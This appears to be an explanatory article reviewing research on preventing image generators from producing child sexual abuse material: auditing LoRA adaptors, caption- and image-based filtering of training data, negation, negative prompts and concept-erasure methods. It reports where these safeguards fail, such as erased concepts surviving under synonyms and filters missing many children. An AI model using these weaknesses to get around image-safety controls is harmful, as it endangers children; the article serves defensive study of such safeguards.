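In November 2025, the UK government proposed letting authorised technology companies and child-safety charities run such tests on models before release, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. A government factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes a separate new offence that covers AI models optimised to create CSAM.

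The legal limits also make it hard to compare studies. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues point out in *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* that there are no standard datasets for evaluating a model's ability to produce CSAM. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, suggests in *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* that testers use related content and behaviour that is lawful.

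Researchers could answer part of the question with harmless substitutes. For example, they could treat construction machines as the prohibited content and train two models on the same pictures. One model would learn from captions that use only the word "crane", and the other from captions that specify the bird or the machine. If the first model drew more machines than the second when prompts described a crane in a marsh, the ambiguous captions would be the likely cause. A similar experiment could test how a model handles a word that leaves age open, such as "worker", using photographs of people aged 25 and 60. It would not involve children or sexual content.

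### Auditing a model without generating images

In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Boston University and Thorn announced a way to check some models for harmful capabilities without producing any images. The method works on LoRA adaptors, small files of weight changes that specialise an existing image generator in a particular style or subject. People share these files on public platforms, and offenders have made some that specialise in CSAM.

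Suriyakumar and colleagues call the method Gaussian probing. It works as follows:

1. The auditor adds the adaptor to the image generator it was made for.
2. The software gives the combined model random noise and no prompt.
3. As the model processes the noise, the software records the activity of chosen internal layers. It never turns the result into an image.
4. The software averages these recordings and passes them to a classifier that has learned from adaptors of known types.

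In the simplest version, the average is

Φ = (1 / mT) · Σ_j Σ_t H_t(ν_j)

Here ν_j is one of m samples of random noise, T is the number of denoising steps, and H_t is the recorded activity at step t. The idea is that adaptors trained on similar content should change the model's internal activity in similar ways, even without a prompt.

The researchers first tested the method on adaptors they had trained themselves, 1,000 on ordinary images and 1,000 on adult pornography. They wanted to know whether the classifier recognised the type of content or only the particular dataset. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1-dev, it separated ordinary from pornographic adaptors well but could barely distinguish two ordinary datasets, which suggests that it recognised the type of content. For SDXL, it seemed to recognise both the content and the dataset.

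Authorised organisations then enabled the researchers to test the method on adaptors specialised in CSAM without possessing them or seeing any illegal images. Gaussian probing identified all 18 of these adaptors for Stable Diffusion 1.5, all 34 for SDXL and all 74 for FLUX.1-dev. It also flagged up to about 4% of the other adaptors, depending on the model and the type of content, though some of the flagged pornographic adaptors may really have involved CSAM.

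The perfect detection rate is encouraging, but the samples were small. A method that catches only 85% of such adaptors would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of catching all 18. False alarms could also burden large platforms. If a platform received 100,000 harmless adaptors in a month, a 1% false positive rate would leave 1,000 for people to review.

A related method needs even less computation because the auditor doesn't have to run the image generator. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) describes how to use the main direction in which an adaptor changes each layer's weights to identify what the adaptor learned.

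WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, a press release about Gaussian probing, describes the method as a way to determine whether a model can produce CSAM. The experiments show only that it can recognise an adaptor that someone trained to produce CSAM. An ordinary image generator might be able to combine children and sexual content without such training, and Suriyakumar and colleagues leave testing these base models to future work.

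Base models would be harder to audit this way because the classifier needs many labelled examples. Thousands of adaptors exist for a popular image generator, but there are far fewer base models, and nobody can lawfully label them by generating CSAM. The method also uses no prompts, so even a reliable audit of a base model's capabilities wouldn't show which words lead to which images, or whether an ordinary user could trigger those capabilities by accident.

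## Filtering training data by words

Testing whether an image generator would combine children with sexual content is legally difficult, but a developer can try to keep the model from learning one of the two. Child-safety groups recommend keeping pictures of children out of training datasets that contain adult sexual content. To do this, the developer has to find those pictures among millions or billions of others. Searching the captions is the cheapest way, but it misses a large share of them, partly because many captions don't mention a child who is in the picture.

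### Why separate children from adult sexual content

Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), written with All Tech Is Human and several technology companies, bases this advice on image generators' ability to combine things that appeared only separately in their training data. Thorn says that when and how models can do this is an open research question.

Thorn expects that keeping the two kinds of image apart will make deliberate misuse harder and make innocuous prompts less likely to produce sexual images of children. There is less evidence for the second effect. Friedrich and colleagues found that adding unsafe training images did not increase unsafe output on ordinary prompts, although they did not test illegal content.

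Thorn recommends that developers of open-source models make "best efforts" to avoid combining pictures of children with adult sexual content in their training data, which is narrower than a general ban on pictures of children. For models that make people look younger, it recommends excluding adult sexual content altogether. Companies that run a model on their own servers can also check prompts and outputs, and Thorn separately recommends that they do.

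### A formal definition

Creţu and colleagues define a concept c by a property, such as "is a person under 18", and a function L_c. The function labels an image x as true if the image depicts something with that property. The training dataset D consists of pairs (x, t), where t is the caption. To filter out a set of concepts C′, the developer finds the pairs

D_C′ = { (x, t) in D : L_c(x) is true for at least one c in C′ }

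and trains the model on the rest of the dataset, D \ D_C′.

The concepts a developer removes from the training data can differ from the one they want to keep the model from generating. For CSAM, the most drastic option is to remove every image of a person. Creţu and colleagues cite earlier researchers who did this and then could not get their model to draw anyone, but few people would want an image generator that can't draw people.

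That leaves a choice between removing images of children and removing images of sexually explicit conduct. Creţu and colleagues chose to remove images of children because "person under 18" is a narrower and less ambiguous concept. Their definition covers photographs, drawings and sculptures, as well as pictures that show only part of a child's body.

L_c(x) depends only on what the image shows, not on the caption t. A filter that searches captions only estimates L_c(x) from t. To measure how accurate the estimates are, researchers need images that people have already labelled.

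### Ten thousand images labelled by hand

*A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (Kireev, Meier and colleagues, 2025) presents such a collection, drawn from Conceptual Captions 3M. About 2.27 million of the Conceptual Captions images were still online. Only 5.3% of their captions contained any of seven common words for children, in singular or plural, so the researchers expected a random sample to include few children. They used an object-detection model to discard images without people, which left 42% of the total, and drew 10,000 of the remaining images at random.

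Two of the researchers labelled every image without using its caption. They followed five rules:

1. A child is anyone under 18.
2. An image counts as "child" if it is more likely than not that at least one person in it is a child.
3. The decision depends on apparent age, so the annotator doesn't look up who the person is.
4. Drawings, cartoons and sculptures of people count.
5. Partly visible bodies and poor-quality images count if the annotator can still recognise a child.

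Under the third rule, a 22-year-old who looks 16 counts as a child and a 17-year-old who looks 20 does not. Labellers can apply the rule without knowing anyone's date of birth. It resembles the American legal test for computer-generated images.

The annotators found a child in 1,675 images and no child in 8,262. They could not agree on the other 63. Kireev and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of about 0.98, which measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

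κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of images on which the annotators agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. The 63 disagreements in 10,000 images give p_o = 0.994, and the proportions of the two labels give p_e ≈ 0.72, so kappa is 0.98. This figure therefore seems to describe agreement after the annotators had discussed their differences. The researchers take the high value as a sign that the task depends little on personal opinion, but the annotators' first, independent judgements may have differed more often, especially about teenagers.

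### Misread captions and silent captions

Kireev and colleagues then gave the captions alone to DeepSeek-V3, a language model, and asked whether each one referred to a child. It flagged 45.9% of the images with children and 3.3% of the others.

Some of the missed captions did refer to children, and the model had misread them. One was "group of high school students standing by locker". The word "student" doesn't specify age, but "high school" and "locker" make it fairly clear that the students are teenagers. A better reader could correct such mistakes.

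Other captions gave no indication that the picture included a child. One was "Athletes racing during the national trials at stadium", and another was about a whale washed up on a beach. No language model could find these children from the text. A third group of captions, such as "happy family on the beach", suggested a child without mentioning one.

Cleaning Conceptual Captions may have made this worse, because Google's software replaced names with general descriptions. A caption that named a famous child actor might now have only "actor" in place of the name. But the problem is older than these captions. *Large image datasets*, a 2020 audit, found children in image classes with names such as "umbrella", "sunglasses" and "screwdriver", which it lists in an appendix.

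Kireev and colleagues did not count how many misses each cause produced, but a later test by Creţu and colleagues gives a partial answer. They gave the same captions to the same language model with different instructions, which defined a child as anyone under 18, real or fictional, and asked whether the image was more likely than not to contain one. They also had the model explain its reasoning before answering. The model now found 58.8% of the images with children, and its false positive rate rose to 5.9%.

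Roughly 13 percentage points of the original misses therefore came from how the researchers worded the question or how the model read the captions. The remaining 41% must include further misreadings and captions that contain no clue. Better language models can reduce only the misreadings.

The language model also wrongly flagged "loft with twins open to the great room", where "twins" probably meant beds, and a caption about a "baby bump". These are familiar problems, the first caused by a word with two senses and the second by a word associated with something that isn't in the picture.

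### Word lists compared with image detectors

Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 ways of finding children in training data. The simplest used word lists compiled mainly from four dictionaries. The shortest list contained only "child" and "children". A list of 211 entries added words that usually mean a young person, and also included ambiguous words such as "girl" because they are so common. The longest list had 556 entries and included words that usually mean something else, such as "lamb". The lists also covered plurals, misspellings and emojis.

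The table gives results for the 10,000 images from Conceptual Captions. LLaVA is a model that answers questions about pictures. In the last row, LLaVA received both the image and its caption, and the software flagged an image if either LLaVA or the longest word list indicated a child.

| Method | What it uses | Child images found | Other images wrongly flagged | Child images missed per billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
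| List of 2, whole words | Caption | 10.6% | 0.3% | 62.6 million |
| List of 211, whole words | Caption | 39.5% | 3.6% | 42.4 million |
| List of 556, whole words | Caption | 46.0% | 6.7% | 37.8 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Caption | 58.8% | 5.9% | 28.8 million |
| LLaVA | Image | 87.9% | 10.9% | 8.5 million |
| LLaVA and list of 556, parts of words | Both | 93.9% | 35.0% | 4.3 million |

The last column applies each detection rate to a dataset of a billion images in which 7% show children, the estimated share in Conceptual Captions. For the best method, the number missed is

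1,000,000,000 × 0.07 × (1 − 0.939) ≈ 4.3 million

Another dataset could contain more or fewer children, but the number would still be large unless children were very rare.

Adding hundreds of words helped, but even the longest list found fewer than half of the images of children. Many of the added words also matched captions that had nothing to do with children, so finding more of the images this way means more false alarms.

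When Creţu and colleagues applied the best method to all the available images in Conceptual Captions, it removed 27.2% of them. Images of children that the method could detect made up only about 6.6% of the dataset, so roughly three-quarters of the removed images were false alarms that showed no children.

### Matching parts of words

Many of these false alarms came from searching for strings of letters inside longer words. A search for "brat" also matches "celebration". Creţu and colleagues measured the effect using 2,000 images they had labelled by hand from LAION-Face, a collection of LAION images with visible faces. When the longest list matched only whole words, it found 32.5% of the images with children and wrongly flagged 4.2% of the others. When it could also match parts of words, it found 37.6% but wrongly flagged 14.8%.

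Those extra matches were no better at finding children than flagging images at random. Among images the whole-word search had not flagged, matching parts of words flagged about 8% of those with children and 11% of those without. The sample contained only 237 images with children, so this difference may be due to chance.

A developer who also uses an image detector can avoid many false alarms, with little loss in detection, by matching only whole words. With another version of LLaVA, whole-word matching lowered the detection rate from 94.0% to 92.1% and the false positive rate from 32.4% to 15.6%.

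### Raw captions and the cost of checking images

Kireev and colleagues expected caption-based detection to do worse on captions noisier than those in Conceptual Captions. Word lists found fewer children in LAION-Face, but DeepSeek-V3 found more, 67.5% compared with 58.8% in Conceptual Captions. Raw alt-text keeps the names and dates that Google removed from Conceptual Captions, and a language model may be able to use them when a word list can't. The images also differ, since every picture in LAION-Face contains a visible face. So raw captions aren't always less informative about age than cleaned ones, though DeepSeek-V3 still missed about a third of the children.

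Word lists remain attractive because they take little computing time. At the speeds that Creţu and colleagues measured, one computer could check two billion captions against the longest list in under two days. Their most accurate methods would take between 10 and 476 years to process as many image-caption pairs one at a time. Using many computers at once would be faster but cost more money. The researchers could not afford to run their most accurate method on the full LAION-Face dataset, so they chose one that found 87.3% of the children. By their estimate, it left about 519,000 images of children in the data.

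### A reported detection rate of 99%

*Neglected Risks* (Caetano, dos Santos and colleagues, 2025) reported a much higher rate. The study also used LLaVA, but showed it only the images. Its best version found 99.0% of the images with children and wrongly flagged 24.4% of the others.

The test was easier in several ways. The images came from Brazilian Instagram posts whose text contained keywords for subjects such as childhood, family, school and the beach, so the test left out children in posts without these keywords. The researchers took 4,500 of these posts and picked 701 with identifiable children and 663 without. They also told the model to ignore drawings and children whose faces weren't visible, both of which Creţu and colleagues counted. The 99.0% was also the highest of 72 results on the same images, so it may be partly luck.

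Caetano and colleagues applied the same version of LLaVA and the same question to 100,000 photographs from Open Images, a large labelled collection, and LLaVA found only 71.7% of the children. This figure is probably too low, because the labels were unreliable. The ambiguity of "girl" affected them as well as the data that the detector was supposed to clean. Some people were labelled both "Girl" and "Woman", and many images labelled "Girl" showed adult women. If LLaVA correctly answered that such an image contained no child, the test counted a miss.

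The wording of the question also affected the results. One version of LLaVA found about 87% of the children in the Instagram images when the question asked only whether there were any. After the researchers added instructions to ignore drawings and hidden faces, the same version found only about 15%, and it wrongly flagged about 62% of the images without children. The detection rates of the other seven versions changed by less than four percentage points. A question used to filter images is itself a safety rule written in words, and a developer who edits it needs to test the filter again.

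### Mothers, women and playgrounds

Removing pictures of children also removes whatever else is in them. To study this, Creţu and colleagues trained models on filtered and unfiltered data and gave them three one-word prompts: "mother", "woman" and "playground". Each model made 50 images per prompt, and people judged them.

The clearest change was in the age of mothers. *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Koltermann, 2026) reports that the unfiltered models often drew mothers with babies. After filtering, the babies disappeared, as intended, but the mothers also looked older, by about 12.5 years in models trained on Conceptual Captions and 8.8 years in models trained on LAION-Face.

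This can happen because the same word captions a mixture of images. Suppose half of the pictures captioned "mother" show a woman with a young child, and these women are 30 on average. In the other half, the women are alone or with adults and are 50 on average. The overall average is 40. A filter that removes exactly the pictures with children raises the average to 50, even though the developer never meant to change the ages of adults.

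A larger dataset would not prevent this. It would leave more pictures of mothers after filtering, but most of them would still not include children.

The effects on the other two words were less consistent. For the prompt "woman", the apparent age of the women did not change significantly, but the filtered LAION-Face model drew more of them as paintings or other artwork. The same model produced fewer recognisable playgrounds, while the filtered Conceptual Captions model did not. Creţu and colleagues suggest that this is because every LAION-Face picture shows a face, and the faces in playgrounds are usually children's. Conceptual Captions has many pictures without people, so enough empty playgrounds probably remained.

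Part of the damage could have come from images that the filters wrongly flagged, so the researchers trained more models on data from filters that made fewer of these errors. On LAION-Face, the mothers were no longer significantly older. On Conceptual Captions, they still looked about 14 years older, and the model now generated fewer playgrounds. More precise filtering therefore doesn't reliably remove the side effects. The results may partly be due to chance, since the researchers trained each filtered model only once.

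A standard measure of image quality would have missed most of this. It changed significantly in only two of eight comparisons, because it averages over many kinds of picture. Thorn had warned that cleaning training data too thoroughly could reduce a model's other abilities. Developers who want to check for that need to test the words likely to lose images, including words that no one put on a list.

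### Filtering as one layer of protection

Creţu and colleagues concluded that current methods of filtering out children gave only limited protection against misuse. They tested filtering on its own, but acknowledge that a company offering a model online would probably combine it with other measures. Thorn also presents its recommendations as parts of a layered approach. A filter that misses 6% of the children can still be useful if later checks on prompts and images stop some of what gets through.

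Adding a second control helps less if it misses the same cases as the first. Two controls that each miss 10% would together miss 1% if their failures were unrelated. In tests by Kireev and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 missed 54.1% of the images with children when it checked the captions, and Amazon's Rekognition software missed 35.9% when it checked the images. Together they missed 24.7%, more than the 19.4% expected if their failures were unrelated. Both may miss a child in the background of a photograph, for example, if the face isn't clearly visible and the caption doesn't mention the child. The failures of two controls that use the same word list would overlap far more, because both would have the same gaps.

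Thorn (2024) announced that nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, had pledged in April 2024 to follow its recommendations. The commitments leave room for interpretation. Meta (2024), for example, promised to apply the principles "as appropriate". Metaphysic, another of the nine, used both human moderators and AI tools to separate the two kinds of content, according to one of Thorn's progress reports.

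Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a review of the first year, reports that leading companies had filtered multiple datasets for CSAM and other abusive material. The review relies partly on what the companies told Thorn. It also warns that more companies need measures against models combining what they learned separately.

Some developers remove sexual content from their training data instead of depictions of children. Runway, a company that makes image and video generators, excludes sexual content involving either minors or adults, according to *Our Approach to Child Safety* (McDowell, 2026). It uses hashes, image classifiers and language models to find this material. It also checks what users upload and try to generate, and its staff review anything flagged.

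This approach doesn't require finding every child, and it should leave most pictures of mothers and playgrounds in the data. But it depends on recognising sexual content, which Creţu and colleagues consider harder to define than "person under 18". McDowell gives no detection or false positive rates, so outsiders can't compare Runway's filter with the ones that researchers have tested. Creţu told Koltermann that many companies endorse child-safety recommendations without disclosing which measures they use or how well those measures work.

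## Steering a model away from a concept by naming it

The filters that researchers have tested all miss some unwanted images, so a finished model may still be able to draw what its developer wanted to keep out. Users and developers can then try to steer the model away from a concept by naming it. A user can write "no" or "without" in the prompt or enter a separate negative prompt, and a developer can change the model's weights. These methods can fail even for words as clear as "red" or "lamp", so ambiguity is not the only cause of failure.

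### "No" and "without" in a prompt

Captions mostly describe what a picture shows. Few people would label a photograph "a desk without a lamp", so a model that learns from captions sees little negation. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this may be why CLIP and similar models handle negation badly. The paper introduces NegBench, which measures the problem with about 79,000 test items.

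In one NegBench task, a model chooses the correct description of an image from four options. Some options say that the image includes an object, and others say that it doesn't. Random guessing would score 25%, and the best of five CLIP models scored 39%. On one set of images, OpenAI's CLIP chose correctly 82% of the time when the right answer said that an object was present, but only 3% of the time when it said that an object was absent.

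The 3% is far below chance because CLIP tends to match a sentence to an image of the object it names, even when the sentence negates it. For example, it tends to match "This image does not include a dog" to a photograph of a dog. CLIP's vectors for 24 affirmative phrases about each object also overlapped with its vectors for 24 negative ones, while a text-only language model separated the two groups clearly.

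Alhamoud and colleagues then trained CLIP further on millions of captions that mentioned objects absent from the image. Its multiple-choice score rose from 39% to 54%. Further training on the original captions lowered the score to 35%, so the gain came from the negative captions. They helped less with image search. When searches included a negation, one version of the training raised the share that returned the right image in the top five from 48% to 58%, but training on the original captions alone raised it to 54.5%.

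Models that answer questions about pictures also struggle with negation. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 of them on 7,379 negated questions, and they did much worse than on the original versions. Performance fell as model size increased, then rose again for the largest models.

Image generators must recognise a negated description and also leave something out of the picture. In *NegT2IBench*, Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) tested eleven generators on 4,800 prompts and checked each image with object detectors and related software. A prompt for "a non-red cup" still required a cup, so a model couldn't pass by drawing nothing. When a prompt asked for one colour, 85.0% of the images were correct, compared with only 31.3% when it excluded one colour.

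Most cups aren't red, so a user who wants a cup of another colour might do better not to mention red. The researchers didn't test prompts that left out the colour, so they couldn't measure how much naming it worsened the results. But the most common reason an image failed a requirement, accounting for 41.5% of failures, was that it showed exactly what the prompt had excluded.

The size of the drop varied between models. FLUX.2-klein-9B's score fell from 72.8% on single positive requirements to 29.0% on single negative ones, while Janus-Pro-7B scored about 55% on both. Giving Stable Diffusion 1.5 a text encoder trained to understand negation raised its overall score only from 14.5% to 14.9%. The image network also has to act on the difference between "red" and "not red", which it had not learned to do.

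*T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) compares open and closed image generators on pairs of prompts, such as one for a desk with a lamp and one for a desk without. Three AI models estimated how clearly the lamp appeared in each image, from 0 to 1, and the researchers subtracted the estimate for the "without" prompt from the estimate for the "with" prompt. A perfect generator would score 1. Given the same prompts, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.093 and three open models averaged 0.027.

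These automatic scores are a poor guide to individual images, because labels based on them agreed with human labels only slightly more often than chance. Human judges saw the unwanted thing in 87.3% of the images that two open models, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512, made from negated prompts. They didn't judge images from closed models.

The open models responded slightly better to an opposite, such as "dirty", than to a negation, such as "not clean". A user who wants a picture of adults may therefore get better results by describing them as adults than by writing "no children". Stating an age also avoids negation, but Castleman and Korolova found that the person in the image may look younger than the stated age.

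Ambiguity can't explain these failures, since "red", "lamp" and "18 years old" are clear. But ambiguity would cause errors even if a model handled negation perfectly. The model could follow the instruction "no children" and still draw a 17-year-old, because in everyday use "children" often excludes teenagers.

### Negative prompts

A negative prompt doesn't require the model to understand "no". The user enters "lamp" in a separate field, and the model's prediction for that word replaces the prediction without text in classifier-free guidance:

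prediction = e(n) + g[e(c) − e(n)]

Here e(c) and e(n) are the noise predictions for the prompt and the negative prompt, and g is the guidance strength. At g = 1, e(n) cancels out, so the negative prompt has no effect. At g = 3, the formula becomes 3e(c) − 2e(n), which subtracts everything in e(n), including features the user wants to keep.

Suppose a user wants a portrait of a man without a beard. Real predictions contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the problem. The first is the push towards a face and the second is the push towards a beard, both measured relative to the prediction made without any text. Let g be 3 and e(c) be (1, 0.4), where the second number is above zero because some portraits of men include beards.

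| Negative prompt | e(n) | Push towards a face | Push towards a beard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| "Beard", if the model had learned beards separately from faces | (0, 1) | 3.0 | −0.8 |
| "Beard", learned from pictures of bearded faces | (0.8, 1) | 1.4 | −0.8 |

The last row is more realistic, since a picture of a beard nearly always includes a face. The negative prompt removes the beard but also more than halves the push towards a face. Raising g to 11 would restore the face to 3.0, but it would also move the beard to −5.6, and such a strong push could distort the image. "Beard" is already a clear word, so more precise wording wouldn't solve this problem.

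An ambiguous word causes a different error. Suppose a user wants a picture of a harbour without machines and enters "crane" as the negative prompt. Let the two numbers now be the pushes towards birds and machines, with e(c) = (0.2, 0.6) for the harbour. If the model associates "crane" mainly with the bird, e(n) might be (0.7, 0.3). At g = 3, the result is (−0.8, 1.2), compared with (0.6, 1.8) without a negative prompt. This removes the birds and leaves the machines. With "tower crane" as the negative prompt and e(n) = (0, 1), the result is (0.6, −0.2), which removes the machines as the user wanted. A real model may not combine the two senses so simply, but a user who notices this kind of error can easily fix it with a more specific term.

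Words that leave age open are harder to deal with. A user who wants adult students might enter "child" as a negative prompt. Pictures of students and pictures of children both often show young faces, classrooms and backpacks, so subtracting "child" could weaken all of these. The formula also pushes the image away from "child" without setting how old the person should look.

### Safe Latent Diffusion

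A user has to think of a negative prompt before it can help. In 2022, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, proposed a version that a developer could write once and apply to every image. Their standard text, S, lists twenty words and phrases for unwanted content, including "violence", "theft" and "weapons". The prediction becomes

e(∅) + g[e(c) − e(∅) − γ], with γ = μ[e(S) − e(∅)]

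Here e(∅) is the prediction without text. The weight μ is calculated separately for each number in the prediction and is zero wherever the prompt's value exceeds the unsafe text's value by at least a chosen threshold. The correction therefore changes only part of the prediction, and it starts after the first few steps to preserve the picture's overall composition. An ordinary negative prompt has neither limit.

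To show why such a control might be needed, the researchers combined an ambiguous phrase about the human body with the names of 50 countries. The phrase could have produced harmless pictures, such as diagrams comparing average builds. For Japan, more than 75% of Stable Diffusion's images contained explicit nudity, compared with an average of 35% across all the countries. The training data was similarly skewed, with explicit nudity in 90% of the 100 images closest to the phrase for Japan, compared with an average of 22%.

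The model had learned to associate Japan with sexual images. Ambiguity doesn't explain why Japan was so different, because the phrase was equally ambiguous for every country. But it probably mattered too, because the association would have had less influence on a prompt that clearly asked for a medical diagram.

The standard text is also ambiguous. Its entry "weapons" could apply to a sword in a museum, and "blood" to a blood donor. The method also requires the model to have learned something about unsafe content. If a developer had removed all unsafe images from the training data, the prediction for S might be a poor guide to what the model should avoid.

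### What an erased word stands for

Anyone who runs an open model can switch off this kind of guidance, so Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, changed the model's weights instead. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), needs only the name of the concept and 1,000 training steps. Retraining Stable Diffusion on filtered data for version 2.0 took 150,000 hours of processor time. Version 2.0 still produced 417 images with exposed body parts on a set of 4,703 test prompts, down from 796 for version 1.4.

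ESD aims to change the probability of each image x to

P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) / P_old(c | x)^η

Here c is the name of the concept, P_old(c | x) is how strongly the original model associates image x with that name, and η is the strength of the erasure. Suppose two images were equally likely before the erasure, and their associations with "car" are 0.8 and 0.2. With η = 1, the first image becomes a quarter as likely as the second.

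Training works as follows:

1. The software makes a copy of the model and freezes its weights.
2. The model being edited starts to generate an image from the name, such as "car", and stops partway.
3. The frozen copy makes two noise predictions for the unfinished image, one with the name, e(c), and one without text, e(∅).
4. The software trains the edited model so that its own prediction for the name matches e(∅) − η[e(c) − e(∅)].

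The last formula works like a negative prompt built into the weights. After training, the word "car" steers the model away from cars.

To erase "car", ESD targets whatever the original model predicts for that word. It uses no definition of a car and no photographs chosen by a person. Erasing "crane" would therefore target a mixture of the bird and the machine. If the word produced mostly birds, the erasure might remove the birds and leave many of the machines.

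A name can also be too narrow. *EAR* (2025) argues that a concept corresponds to countless words and phrases, and that erasing a single word is especially inadequate in image generators built like language models. *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) criticises erasure methods that rely only on text, because a word's vector may not match everything that people would recognise in a picture. It proposes specifying the target with images as well as text.

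Gandikota and colleagues found that the result also depended on which weights they changed. Changing only the cross-attention layers, which connect the prompt to the image, mainly affected prompts that named the concept. When they erased "Van Gogh" this way, other artists' styles stayed almost the same. Changing the other layers removed aspects of the style from many artists' work. They recommended changing these other layers to erase nudity, which can appear in an image even if the prompt doesn't mention it. The same reasoning would apply to a person's age.

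### Damage to related concepts and synonyms left intact

A good erasure method should remove a concept under all its names and leave everything else alone. In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) tested five methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with EraseBench, a collection of more than 100 concepts. When they erased "cat", for example, they also tested other words for cats, such as "kitten" and "tabby", and similar animals, such as "tiger". The table shows how often CLIP recognised the requested thing in the images, averaged over ten erased concepts.

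| Method | Erased concept | Synonyms and close variants | Similar things to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 86.5% | 90.2% | 85.0% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 50.5% | 65.9% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 68.3% | 82.7% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 20.0% | 65.4% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 37.7% | 66.4% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 39.1% | 64.3% |

Every method was better at removing the named concept than at removing its synonyms and variants. UCE did the least damage to similar concepts but also removed the least of the named concept. The other four lowered the score for similar concepts by about 20 percentage points. CLIP makes some recognition errors, but they can't easily explain such large differences between the original and edited models.

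"Cat", "kitten" and "tiger" are clear words, so ambiguity didn't cause these failures. Erasing "cat" left "kitten" partly intact but also affected pictures of tigers, which look like cats. A kitten is a young cat, yet a developer who erases a general word can't assume that the erasure covers the words for particular ages.

General words were even less effective in tests by Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. They applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion and generated about 20,000 images with each edited model. After they erased a category such as "vehicle", members such as "car" still appeared in more than 80% of cases for six of the categories. People who caption a photograph of a car probably seldom call it a vehicle, so the model may have learned only a weak link between "vehicle" and many of the pictures that the word covers.

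Erasure also affected unrelated parts of an image. In one example, the researchers erased "couch" and asked for a blue couch and a potted plant, and the blue appeared on the plant instead. Across all the concepts meant to stay, accuracy fell from about 92% to between 53% and 68%, depending on the erasure method and the software that judged the images. It fell most for the concepts closest to the erased one.

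*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) attributes such damage to entanglement. Horses often appear in training images with jockeys, saddles and racetracks, so the model's knowledge of horses isn't confined to the word "horse". Erasure damages these related concepts more when it is stronger or when they are more closely linked to the target. A weaker or more local erasure can leave enough of the link for a prompt about a jockey to produce a horse. The link is one of association, since "horse" isn't a meaning of "jockey".

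How researchers choose the target can make this worse. *Unlearn in Context* (2026) points out that most methods train on an isolated keyword, although the model learned the concept from full captions and scenes. When a model generates an image from the keyword alone, it fills in a background and other details. The erasure can then affect those details as well as the concept.

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish between erasure methods that make images of the concept less likely in general and those that only disrupt how a prompt guides the model towards them. In the second case, much of the model's visual knowledge of the concept could remain. They also found a tension between limiting side effects and making the erasure robust.

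Newer methods can reduce the dependence on exact wording. *OPSD-Erase* (2026) trained a model to draw a dog whenever a prompt asked for a cat, then tested it with prompts that had different wording and structure. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, no other method in the comparison produced fewer cats from these prompts, and on the newer model Z-Image, *OPSD-Erase* produced the fewest. Other images stayed close to their original quality. The test used one pair of animals with clear names, so it doesn't show whether the method could handle a word with several senses.

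### Removing one sense of a word

A developer might want to remove the machine meaning of "crane" from a model and keep the bird. The simplest approach is to erase a more specific phrase, such as "tower crane". The EraseBench results suggest that the model could still produce the machine when prompted with other names, and that its images of similar machines could get worse. The word "crane" alone might also still produce some machines, because the phrase and the word have different vectors.

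Another approach is to find the separate senses inside the model. White and Cotterell changed which kind of crane appeared by editing the word's vector, but they did this for individual prompts and didn't change the model's weights. *DifFRACT* (2026) looks further inside an image generator, at features, or patterns of activity that ideally each correspond to one concept. For the prompt "a bat", the model drew the animal all five times, but features related to baseball were also active.

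The researchers then amplified five of the baseball features. At a moderate strength, a baseball bat appeared next to the animal. At a higher strength, a baseball player replaced the animal in most of the images. A sense of a word can therefore be present in a model even when ordinary outputs don't show it, and a developer who looked at only a few images could wrongly conclude it was gone.

Suppressing such features might let a developer remove one sense and keep the other. But removing a sense permanently is harder than amplifying a feature for one image, because the same features may contribute to other concepts. Removing "baseball bat", for example, might also affect images of baseball players. The approach is even less certain to work for "girl", because its uses for children and adults may not have separate features.

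### Retraining the text encoder

*Safe-CLIP* (Poppi, Poppi and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to the text encoder, training it to treat an unsafe caption like a similar safe one. For example, "a man smashes a shop window" might get nearly the same vector as "a man looks in a shop window". An image generator that used the encoder would tend to draw the second scene for either caption.

The training data consisted of 165,000 sets of four items: a safe image, its caption, and an unsafe version of each. The researchers kept a frozen copy of the original CLIP and trained a new version with four objectives. Two of them redirect unsafe content, and two preserve the vectors of safe content. For captions, the simplest objective of each kind is

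Redirection: −(1/N) · Σ_i cos(T(u_i), T₀(s_i))

Preservation: −(1/N) · Σ_i cos(T(s_i), T₀(s_i))

Here s_i is a safe caption, u_i is its unsafe version, T is the new text encoder, T₀ is the frozen one, and N is the number of sets in a batch. Training minimises both expressions, so the first moves the unsafe caption's vector towards the safe caption's original vector, and the second keeps the safe caption's vector where it was. The other two objectives match captions with images, much as CLIP's original training did. The researchers trained the image encoder alongside the text encoder.

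Stable Diffusion's image network was trained with the original CLIP, but it can use the new encoder without further training because ordinary captions still have nearly the same vectors.

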